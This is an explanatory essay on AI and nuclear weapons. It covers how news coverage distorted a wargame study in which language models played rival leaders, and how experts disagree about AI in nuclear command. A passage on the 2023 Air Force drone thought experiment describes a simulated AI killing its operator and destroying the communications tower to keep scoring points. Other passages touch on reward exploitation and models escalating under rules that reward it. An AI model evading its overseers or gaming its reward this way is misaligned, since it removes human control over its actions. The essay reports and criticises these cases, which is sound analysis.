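Singer argues in AI Frontiers that the films' old story of AI with nuclear weapons has drawn researchers, funders and governments toward the least likely danger, when they should be working on arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons. He lists a dozen or so funders of research on AI and nuclear war, including the Pentagon, Anthropic and the MacArthur Foundation.

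He is right that imagining a hostile machine suggests the wrong remedy for most of the other dangers. Keeping AI away from the launch codes would not help a president who has read a mistaken intelligence summary. But he doesn't show that films caused the spending. Much of the research he has in mind also examines how models behave when they advise or play leaders, which has little to do with *The Terminator*.

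Fiction can also make a weapon look more practical than it is. According to New America, a group of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals, led by the novelist Jerry Pournelle, promoted a space-based missile shield to Reagan. Reagan used language from their reports in the 1983 speech that launched the Strategic Defense Initiative. The government spent billions of dollars on it and got little that could intercept a missile.

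The film scholar David Kirby makes the opposite case from Singer's. He uses the term "WarGames Effect" for scientists who advise on films to frighten the public into acting, and compares them to the Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge a future he can still avoid. Kirby told MEL Magazine that advisers on two 1998 asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. *The Terminator* may have increased the giggle factor for AI, since an official can dismiss a serious worry by saying nobody plans to build Skynet.

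*WarGames* worked as a warning partly because Ware had already identified a specific weakness and officials knew how to start fixing it. *The Terminator* offers much less practical guidance. A defense ministry could refuse to connect an AI to its missiles, but it would learn nothing from the film about how to check a warning or slow down a crisis. Some films without a hostile machine are more useful for those purposes. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a fictional president has 18 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, a danger that would exist without any AI.

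## How news coverage distorts the debate

Far more people read headlines about research on AI and nuclear war than read the papers. In February 2026, the claim that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises spread especially widely. It came from a real experiment, but much of the coverage left readers believing things the experiment does not support.

A report can mislead in this way without containing an outright falsehood. Four kinds of distortion are common in stories about AI and nuclear weapons:

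- The report changes what the researchers measured, for example by turning a threat into a strike.
- It drops the conditions that produced the result, such as a rule that rewards escalation.
- It merges advice with launch authority, so that a model playing a game seems close to controlling real missiles.
- Its pictures show robots or mushroom clouds, whatever the text is about.

### What the 95% counts

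The 95% figure comes from Payne, who had language models play rival leaders in 21 games. It means 20 of those games, but he uses it for two different results. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides at least announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and he adds that crossing the threshold for tactical use was "less common". In a later passage, it is the share of games that "saw tactical nuclear use".

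These statements seem to contradict each other, but they mostly count different things. Each game had two sides, so there were 42 sides in all, and each model played 14 of them. Combining the paper's percentages for each model with its totals for whole games gives this breakdown:

| What is counted | Nuclear signalling or higher | "Tactical use" level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side reached the level | 21 of 21 (100%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
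| Games in which both sides reached it | 20 of 21 (95%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Sides that reached it | 41 of 42 (98%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Individual moves at that level | At least 268 of about 650 (41%) | At most 70 of about 650 (11%) |

Tactical use was therefore less common than signalling if we count sides, and much less common if we count moves. The paper lists 28 moves at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn. The 11% is an upper limit because the total would reach 70 only if both sides also made such a move on the last turn of every game.

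The headline claim that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games may also be inaccurate, because Payne's count includes threats to attack cities as well as actual strikes. According to the paper, a side made such a threat without earlier nuclear use three times. If those were three different games and no strike followed in any of them, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81%. If strikes did follow, the 95% figure is correct. Payne has put the game records online, and a move-by-move count would settle the question. Even 81% is high, so the discrepancy affects the accuracy of the headline more than the overall result.

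The count also includes strikes that no model chose. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidental escalations across the 21 games. Some of these accidents may have turned a threat into a strike.

The post's title is a parody. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars came from the accident rule and one from a model's decision, so the title is accurate, but readers learn nothing from it about real accidents. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in only 1 of the 21 games, so an editor could also have written that AI declined to start one in 95% of games. That headline would have been equally accurate and misleading about how the models behaved.

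### From the paper to the headlines

Payne posted the paper in mid-February. In a blog post that King's College London republished, he used the stronger description, writing that "nuclear use was near-universal." Outlets that wrote that AI had "used" nuclear weapons in almost every game were therefore following his own wording.

The post also contains a mistake that made the results look less alarming. It states that rivals de-escalated in 25% of cases after tactical nuclear use, and journalists repeated that figure. In the paper, 25% is the rate for all nuclear-level moves, including mere announcements, and the rate for tactical use is 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

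King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives conflicting accounts of the 95% figure. The headline is accurate, and the text explains that tactical use was less common. But the first sentence describes the models as "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios, which is stronger than announcing that weapons are under consideration. Further down, the release quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use.

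King's seems to have toned down the release after publishing it. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an anonymous critique, quotes a version in which the method allowed analysis "in unprecedented depth", where the page now reads "in detail". The web address still contains the words "first large-scale", though the study covered only 21 games. The critique found no correction notice. It dates the original release to February 24, but the page is now dated February 27, by which time many outlets had already run the story.

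New Scientist published its article on February 25 under the headline "AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations". Payne's models were playing leaders, so they weren't recommending anything. This matters because armed forces might ask a model for advice, and the headline suggests that Payne tested the advice models give.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* appeared a day later. It reported that nuclear weapons "were used in 95%" of the games and that the models seemed willing to use them "without reservations" in several scenarios. "Without reservations" is an overstatement, since the paper describes GPT-5.2 as trying to confine its strikes to military targets. But Axios also interviewed Payne and printed his most important caveat, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He said he was concerned about models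 that advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

As the story spread, reports and readers changed what the 95% measured. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* kept it as a share of games. Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* had AIs launching nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions. By the count above, that share would be at most 11%. Others remembered the figure as a share of AI models or agents, although Payne tested only three models. *AI Hype Goes Nucular* recounts a friend announcing over dinner that 95% of AI models deploy nuclear weapons in war games, and the anonymous critic remembered the claim as 95% of AI agents being ready to launch global nuclear destruction.

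Other details changed too:

- The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude "advocated nuclear strikes in 64% of runs". The 64% is the share of Claude's games in which it at least threatened to attack cities. The same article did explain the accident rule.
- HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* attributed to all three models the view that nuclear risk was preferable to "certain strategic defeat". That phrase comes from GPT-5.2's reasoning on the last turn of one game.
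- Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* called nuclear escalation "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario, though it also told readers that the study had not been through peer review. A result that is frequent under rules that reward escalation may be quite avoidable under other rules.

Headlines had little room for those rules, and none of the headlines quoted here mentions that a side gained territory by escalating further than its rival. Some readers, including the person who wrote *AI Hype Goes Nucular*, could not learn more from the New Scientist article because it was behind a paywall.

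The strongest version reached a database that policymakers might consult. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards with machine-written summaries. The title of its entry, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), suggests all-out war rather than a battlefield strike, but only 3 of the 21 games ended in all-out war. The summary also credits the study to King's "and other institutions", although Payne is its only author. According to the site, its entries are not the OECD's official views.

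The LessWrong post complains that the public came away thinking AI was more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show that. He does compare the models with the human record of avoiding nuclear use since 1945, but leaders in real crises have faced consequences that his models did not.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The story broke during a public fight over military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits. On February 24, the day the critic gives for the King's release, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to agree. When the deadline passed, Trump banned the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk.

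The standoff between the Pentagon and Anthropic made any study of Claude and war more newsworthy. Axios mentioned it in its report, and Common Dreams ended with it. The website Boing Boing wrote that the paper "arrives like a perfectly-timed redeemer". The Pentagon and Anthropic were not arguing about whether a chatbot should launch nuclear missiles, but a reader who saw both stories together could easily have thought they were.

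The anonymous critic suspects that someone promoted the study that week for political reasons. The critic's only evidence is the order of events. A simpler explanation is that universities routinely publicize new papers and editors prefer research that bears on the week's news.

People who debunk a story can also distort it. The critique correctly points out that the study was small and had no human comparison. But it says Claude's undefeated record in games without a deadline rested on three games, when the paper lists six. It also faults the paper for omitting the exact model versions, which are in one of the paper's tables.

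### The drone that "killed" its operator

An earlier story about military AI went wrong at a different stage. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to control it.

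The society published this in its conference summary, under a subheading about whether Skynet was already here. News outlets around the world reported it at the start of June, and some headlines did not make clear that nobody had died. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment".

The speaker made the original mistake, and journalists who repeated his account quoted him accurately, though they could have asked the Air Force before publishing. Once the Air Force denied the story, they could print a clear correction saying the event had never happened. No single correction could fix the 95% story, because Payne had run the games and one defensible reading of his results produces that number.

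People kept repeating Hamilton's example after the correction because the problem it illustrates is real. A system that earns points for hitting targets may treat the person who can stop it as an obstacle, and researchers have seen many programs exploit badly designed scoring rules in harmless settings. The story was a useful illustration of that problem, but it was not evidence that a military drone had behaved this way, and it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

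### Robots and ruined cities

King's illustrated its press release with an image of a person facing a ruined city and a burning globe above a robotic hand. Payne's blog post has a picture of President Kennedy with robot advisers, and its title, "Shall we play a game?", is a line from *WarGames*. HotHardware used an image from *WarGames*. All three were about software that generates text and has no physical form.

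Even articles that reject the idea of a hostile machine can be illustrated with one. Slovic and Lin argue in their title that AI needs no "evil intent" to start a nuclear war, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran the article with an image file named "president-robot-hand". The magazine War on the Rocks chose a plainer illustration for League and Dawson's article on AI players in wargames, a photograph from a war-gaming course.

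*Better Images of AI* (2023) is a guide by Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte for people who make and choose pictures of AI. They argue that images of humanoid robots, glowing brains and outstretched machine hands misrepresent the technology and hide the people who build and use it. This criticism fits the nuclear stories well, because the people most likely to matter are an analyst, a briefer and a president. However, the guide draws on specialists' views and does not measure how pictures change readers' beliefs.

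### What studies of news coverage have found

The best evidence on where exaggeration in the news starts comes from health coverage. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. When a release exaggerated the paper's advice to readers, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when the release did not. For overstated claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81% and 18%.

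These are correlations from a different field, health research, but the pattern fits the 95% story. Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in material the university had approved. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, which weakens the excuse that universities must overstate results to get noticed.

Studies have found AI news coverage less gloomy than the nuclear stories might suggest. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) found that nearly 60% of articles in eight months of British coverage were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. Chuan, Tsai and Cho's *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019) covered five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically.

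Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither looked at nuclear weapons, but they suggest that alarm is only one way coverage can go wrong. A news story that repeats a contractor's claims about faster targeting may also mislead readers about the risk of war, and it's less likely than an alarmist one to provoke a rebuttal.

### Public fear and nuclear policy

Many Americans worried that AI threatened humanity well before the 95% story. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% a few months later. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity's future.

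Much of the gap between 46% and 61%, in polls taken within about a month of each other, is probably due to wording, since something can be a risk to humanity's future without killing everyone. Neither question mentioned nuclear war. Someone who worries about extinction may be thinking of an engineered disease or a robot uprising, or may have no particular cause in mind. The polls therefore don't show how many people expect AI to start a nuclear war, and they were not designed to measure the effect of any news story.

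News coverage of a survey of specialists has caused a similar confusion. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked researchers who work on language software whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% agreed. After Stanford's 2023 AI Index included the result, news stories said a third of researchers feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The survey question used nuclear war only as a measure of severity, but a hurried reader could take the news stories' phrase to mean that AI would start one.

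No study seems to show that news coverage of AI has changed a government's nuclear policy. Most of the official promises on human control were also in place before February 2026, which makes a large effect from the 95% story less likely. The most direct link to policy is the LessWrong post's report that a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee shared the story while promoting related legislation. This shows that a legislator found the number useful, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

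Coverage might still influence policy in ways that are hard to measure, for example by affecting what legislators ask officials. If legislators mainly ask whether a chatbot has the launch codes, officials can truthfully say no and avoid harder questions about who checks intelligence reports written by AI.

### The case for alarming headlines

Some exaggeration may be worth it if it gets people to notice a real danger. Few people would have read a paper of more than 40 pages on escalation ladders, but the story reached Newsweek, Vox and NPR. Payne's central worry, that models already shape how human strategists think, was also reasonable. Readers who remembered only that AI can behave recklessly in a simulated crisis still learned something true. The drone story also introduced many people to the problem of badly chosen goals.

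This is a fair defense of covering the research prominently, but a weaker one of misreporting it. The accurate result was striking enough. The games rewarded escalation, and in 20 of the 21, at least one AI player threatened cities or used nuclear weapons. Readers who have heard only that AI launches missiles 95% of the time don't know about the reward, so they can't ask whether a real adviser would face similar incentives. They will probably want to keep AI away from the launch button, which is sensible but would not prevent a mistaken briefing.

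Exaggeration also makes the underlying work easier to dismiss. *AI Hype Goes Nucular* treats the whole story as a distraction from the Pentagon's actual use of AI, and argues that calling chatbots morally bad flatters their makers by implying that chatbots can really think. The complaint about distraction is persuasive for that week, when Anthropic's contract and a coming war with Iran deserved attention. But it's a poor reason to ignore Payne's findings about deadlines and deception, which don't depend on whether a model "really" thinks.

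Reassuring titles can also overstate the evidence. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear first use usually came when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and often stayed limited. That helps correct the image of automatic, all-out nuclear war, but simulations can't establish the title's prediction, just as Payne's games couldn't establish the opposite.

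Researchers can make their work harder to misread by stating its limits where a hurried journalist will see them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 3, 2026) presents the nuclear benchmark that the company built with CSIS. Its title refers only to how models "answer nuclear-policy questions", and its third paragraph begins, "We do not think AI should make nuclear decisions." A careless headline could still present the study's low rate of nuclear recommendations as proof that AI is safe to consult in a crisis.

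## What experts warn of and where they disagree

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known public warning about global catastrophe, which is represented by midnight. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's main reason, given in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), is that Russia, China and the United States have become more aggressive and nationalistic, while cooperation on nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and AI is collapsing.

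AI is therefore one cause among many. Besides nuclear war, the board fears that AI could help someone design a new pathogen, or fill public debate with false information. On nuclear command, the board wrote in a separate section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), that relying too much on "black-box systems" could be seriously dangerous even with a person involved in every decision.

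The evidence for that claim is thin. The board cites the head of US Strategic Command, who said that decision-support systems for nuclear weapons might conceivably include AI but that a human would always make the final decision. It mentions no accident, experiment or particular system. Better evidence has appeared since, including the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

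The board wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' section on nuclear weapons ends with three recommendations, none of which concerns AI: to keep to the limits of the expiring New START treaty, to open talks on nuclear doctrine and crisis communication, and not to resume nuclear testing.

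### Why the Clock is not a probability

The Clock first appeared in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, set it until he died in 1973, drawing on conversations with scientists and policy experts. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts chaired by University of Chicago astrophysicist Daniel Holz now sets it. This board consults a second one that includes eight Nobel laureates.

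The board members who set the Doomsday Clock look at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but they have no formula for turning these into a time. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that the board does not set the time by feeding data into computers. The Bulletin says in its FAQ, which Middle East Transparent republished, that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool".

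The Doomsday Clock's setting is not a probability, because it doesn't refer to a defined event within a set period, such as a nuclear war within ten years. Its settings also can't be compared directly as measures of risk, because the board now judges climate change and biotechnology as well, and a 13-day crisis can begin and end between two settings. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the Bulletin moved it back to 12 minutes the following year. If the time left measured risk, the world would now be about five times as dangerous as it was during that crisis.

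The Clock is better understood as the judgment of a group of specialists about whether the world is moving in the right direction. The four-second change shows that they thought 2025 was a bad year, but not how much of the change was due to AI.

### The laureates in Chicago and Rome

In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and about 60 nuclear experts spent three days in Chicago drawing up advice for world leaders. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) called the risks from AI and other emerging technologies "unprecedented and serious", and asked for more international dialogue about them. It also asked nuclear-armed states to:

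- ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command;
- allow more time to decide whether information is reliable and whether to use force;
- require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The signatories based their first two requests on the fallibility of AI and the third on the fallibility of humans. They cited no evidence of either, which is normal for a declaration.

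The two-person rule would be a large change for the United States, where the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. It would protect better against a reckless leader than against a misleading briefing, because two people who read the same faulty summary could make the same mistake. More time to decide would help with both problems.

UChicago News reported that the participants still wanted AI to help monitor possible nuclear tests. A reporter who attended for Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* asked a dozen or so of the experts about AI and nuclear weapons. They thought combining the two was inevitable and probably already happening, but many were less sure what it would mean. Mallory Stewart, a senior arms control official under Biden, wanted to reduce risk as much as possible and reassess constantly, but thought cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem.

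A second assembly met at the Vatican in July 2026. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), its more than 200 participants included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The assembly's Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), covers AI much more broadly and calls for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. Its signatories also want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

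They did not define "reckless", so a government could sign such a treaty and maintain that its own use of AI was careful. The participants knew that terms were a problem. Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, helped to organize the meeting, and its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that participants kept returning to what meaningful human control could mean when AI affects the information people rely on.

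These warnings come from overlapping groups of people. Holz chairs the board that sets the Clock, teaches at the university that hosted the Chicago meeting, and spoke at the press conference for the Rome Declaration. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, signed the Chicago declaration and commented on the Rome assembly. The Clock and the two declarations are therefore not three independent assessments, though their warnings may still be right.

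### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has mostly warned against letting machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 he urged all countries to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use, according to the United Nations. That December he told the Security Council that humanity's fate must never be left to the "black box" of an algorithm, according to UN Geneva (2024). He called the possible integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming. In September 2025 he told the council that decisions on nuclear use "must rest with humans — not machines", according to the United Nations meeting account.

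These statements are about what governments should do. They do not cover the information on which a decision is based, or show how likely Guterres thinks a machine-ordered launch is.

### The missing number

None of these warnings includes an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, and neither do two of the more careful expert reports, by SIPRI in 2025 and the Federation of American Scientists in 2026. The Federation's report describes a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, who sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups. They considered research and development less risky and thought decision support could present "extreme risks". Their ranking was qualitative and came from a discussion among invited specialists, not from a survey with a fixed question.

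Other figures in the public debate, such as Christiano's 10% for an AI takeover and the 36% from the survey of language researchers, measure something else.

To isolate AI's share of the risk of nuclear war, forecasters would have to make two estimates, one for the world they expect and one for the same world without military AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they put the annual risk at 1.2% with AI and 1% without it. AI would then add 0.2 percentage points, or a sixth of the total. That could be the net result of faster warfare adding 0.4 points and better early warning removing 0.2, in which case someone who warned about the first effect and someone who praised the second could both be correct.

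Such an estimate would be hard to check. The chance of getting through ten years without a nuclear war would be about 89% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower one, so a peaceful decade would be almost no evidence of which was right. A survey could still show where experts disagree, as long as it asked about particular uses of AI.

### How much AI to allow in nuclear command

Apart from the few who have proposed a dead hand, experts agree that a human should order any nuclear launch, but they disagree about the steps before that. The table compares the views of three experts: Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association; Austin Long, an MIT researcher and former Pentagon official who wrote a paper for the roundtable; and Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation.

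| Use of AI | Kimball | Long | Peters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Only if physically cut off from launch authority | Useful, with a modest risk of false alarms compared with today's system | Not discussed |
| Nuclear targeting | No | Useful for planning, but risky if software redesigns an attack under way | Useful for comparing strike options |
| Advice in a crisis | Language models are too unreliable | Possible, with considerable caution | Yes, as one source among others |
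| Ordering a launch | Never without human approval | Extremely risky | Never |

Kimball comes closest of the three to wanting AI kept out of nuclear operations, but he would allow it in early warning. In his July 2026 speech in Italy for the Arms Control Association, he argued that nuclear operations cannot tolerate software whose behavior nobody can predict. He also thinks nuclear deterrence is dangerous and wants governments to move away from it, so more reliable software would answer only some of his objections. Peters and Long take deterrence as given and ask how AI could make it work better or more safely.

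Kimball's ban on AI in targeting would also be hard to define. Long points out that American analysts already use machine learning to sort the satellite images on which much US targeting, nuclear and conventional, is based. He thinks this has caused no risky results so far and may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kimball objects to software that selects targets, but a program that determines which images an analyst sees already influences which targets are chosen.

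Long describes a similar problem with advice to the president. Suppose an aide replaced the black book, the binder of strike options, with a tablet showing the same pages. Designers might then add three-dimensional displays, and later links to other databases. The tablet might next offer information the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally recommend a course of action with its pros and cons. Each step could look reasonable, but the result would be an AI adviser that nobody would have accepted at the start. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and wants a new review, new tests and new authorization before a support tool moves closer to a decision.

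Peters would take that last step deliberately, at least for military planners. In his example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. An AI model trained on Chinese decision-making estimates a 68% chance that China would attack American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Planners would weigh this against other advice. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

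His aim is to avoid inadvertent escalation, which is also what many critics of military AI want. But no one could check the model's 12% total for a nuclear response without many similar crises to compare it with. SIPRI's researchers add that AI is good at solving puzzles, such as where a missile will land, and much worse at mysteries, such as what an adversary intends. A model could still help by suggesting a Chinese reaction that planners had overlooked, but a busy commander might instead remember the percentages, which would be the least trustworthy part of its answer.

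Some experts take a position between Kimball's and Peters's, accepting AI in some roles with safeguards. Most roundtable participants seem to hold this view, as do the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network. Gryazin regards AI as already embedded in intelligence and planning, and focuses on giving leaders more time and the means to challenge its output.

Experts also disagree about how far integration has gone. In March 2026 the current head of Strategic Command told Congress, in a statement Kimball quoted, that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. In June Scharre and Depp wrote that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear command from cyberattack. Both statements can be true, because the commander was describing the analysis of large amounts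 of data, and neither statement identifies which nuclear systems contain AI.

### Whether researchers are studying the wrong danger

Singer thinks much of this effort is misdirected. He argues in AI Frontiers that research, grants and policy follow the most dramatic scenario, and his complaint about the influence of films is part of that argument. He refers to scores of studies and millions of dollars in grants from funders including the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Future of Life Institute. He proposes strengthening defenses so that racing brings less advantage, teaching political and military leaders what AI can really do, and prioritizing limits on hypersonic weapons over rules about AI and nuclear launch.

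Singer begins with a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and he describes it as accurate. The headline exaggerated the findings of Payne's experiment, which had no human players. Singer then argues that such studies matter too little to real decisions.

The best reply to him is that most policy research already concerns decision support and misperception. The SIPRI paper, for example, mentions AI in nuclear command and delivery systems but sets both aside to examine decision-support software and conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. It warns less about removing humans from decisions than about undermining the conditions in which they can use their judgment.

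In the Federation of American Scientists report, fully automated launch is the extreme end of one of eight categories, and most of the recommendations are about testing, human judgment and communication between specialists. Long shares Singer's complaint about films, calling *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator* "unhelpful for real-world understanding".

Among the funders Singer names, the Carnegie Corporation supported SIPRI's paper and the Future of Life Institute supported the roundtable. Some of the money he complains about has therefore gone to the subjects he wants researchers to study.

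Other recent work supports this view. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) brought together 20 specialists to discuss subjects including early warning, intelligence assessment and arms control. Slovic and Lin warned in October that AI could amplify human blind spots, and Agahi wrote about early warning in November.

These examples show that research on the less dramatic dangers exists, but not that it makes up most of the field. SIPRI researchers wrote in 2025 that the effect of non-nuclear military AI on escalation remained "relatively underexplored", which supports Singer. But Singer does not sort grants by subject and add up the amounts, so his article can't show what share of the money goes to launch scenarios.

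His criticism fits political statements better than it fits policy research. Guterres's warnings and the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi are both about who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Long says agreements to keep humans central to decisions are important, but calls them "the lowest-hanging fruit".

However, Singer goes too far in treating a leader who asks AI for advice as nearly as implausible as one who lets AI make the decision. A chatbot can influence a president who never consults it, because an analyst may have used it to write the briefing. Long also gives a reason to keep some attention on automated launch. A ruler who trusts neither his generals nor a successor might want an AI copy of his judgment to take over after his death. Long doesn't know whether anyone could build one, but he can see why such a ruler would fund an attempt.

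Singer and the people he criticizes agree more about what to do first than his article suggests. He wants to restrict hypersonic weapons because they leave leaders less time to decide. For the same reason, Gryazin wants governments to keep fewer weapons ready for immediate launch, test their hotlines and announce military exercises in advance. The laureates in Chicago also asked for longer decision times. Limiting missiles would require a treaty between rivals, but a government could lower the readiness of some of its own weapons without one.
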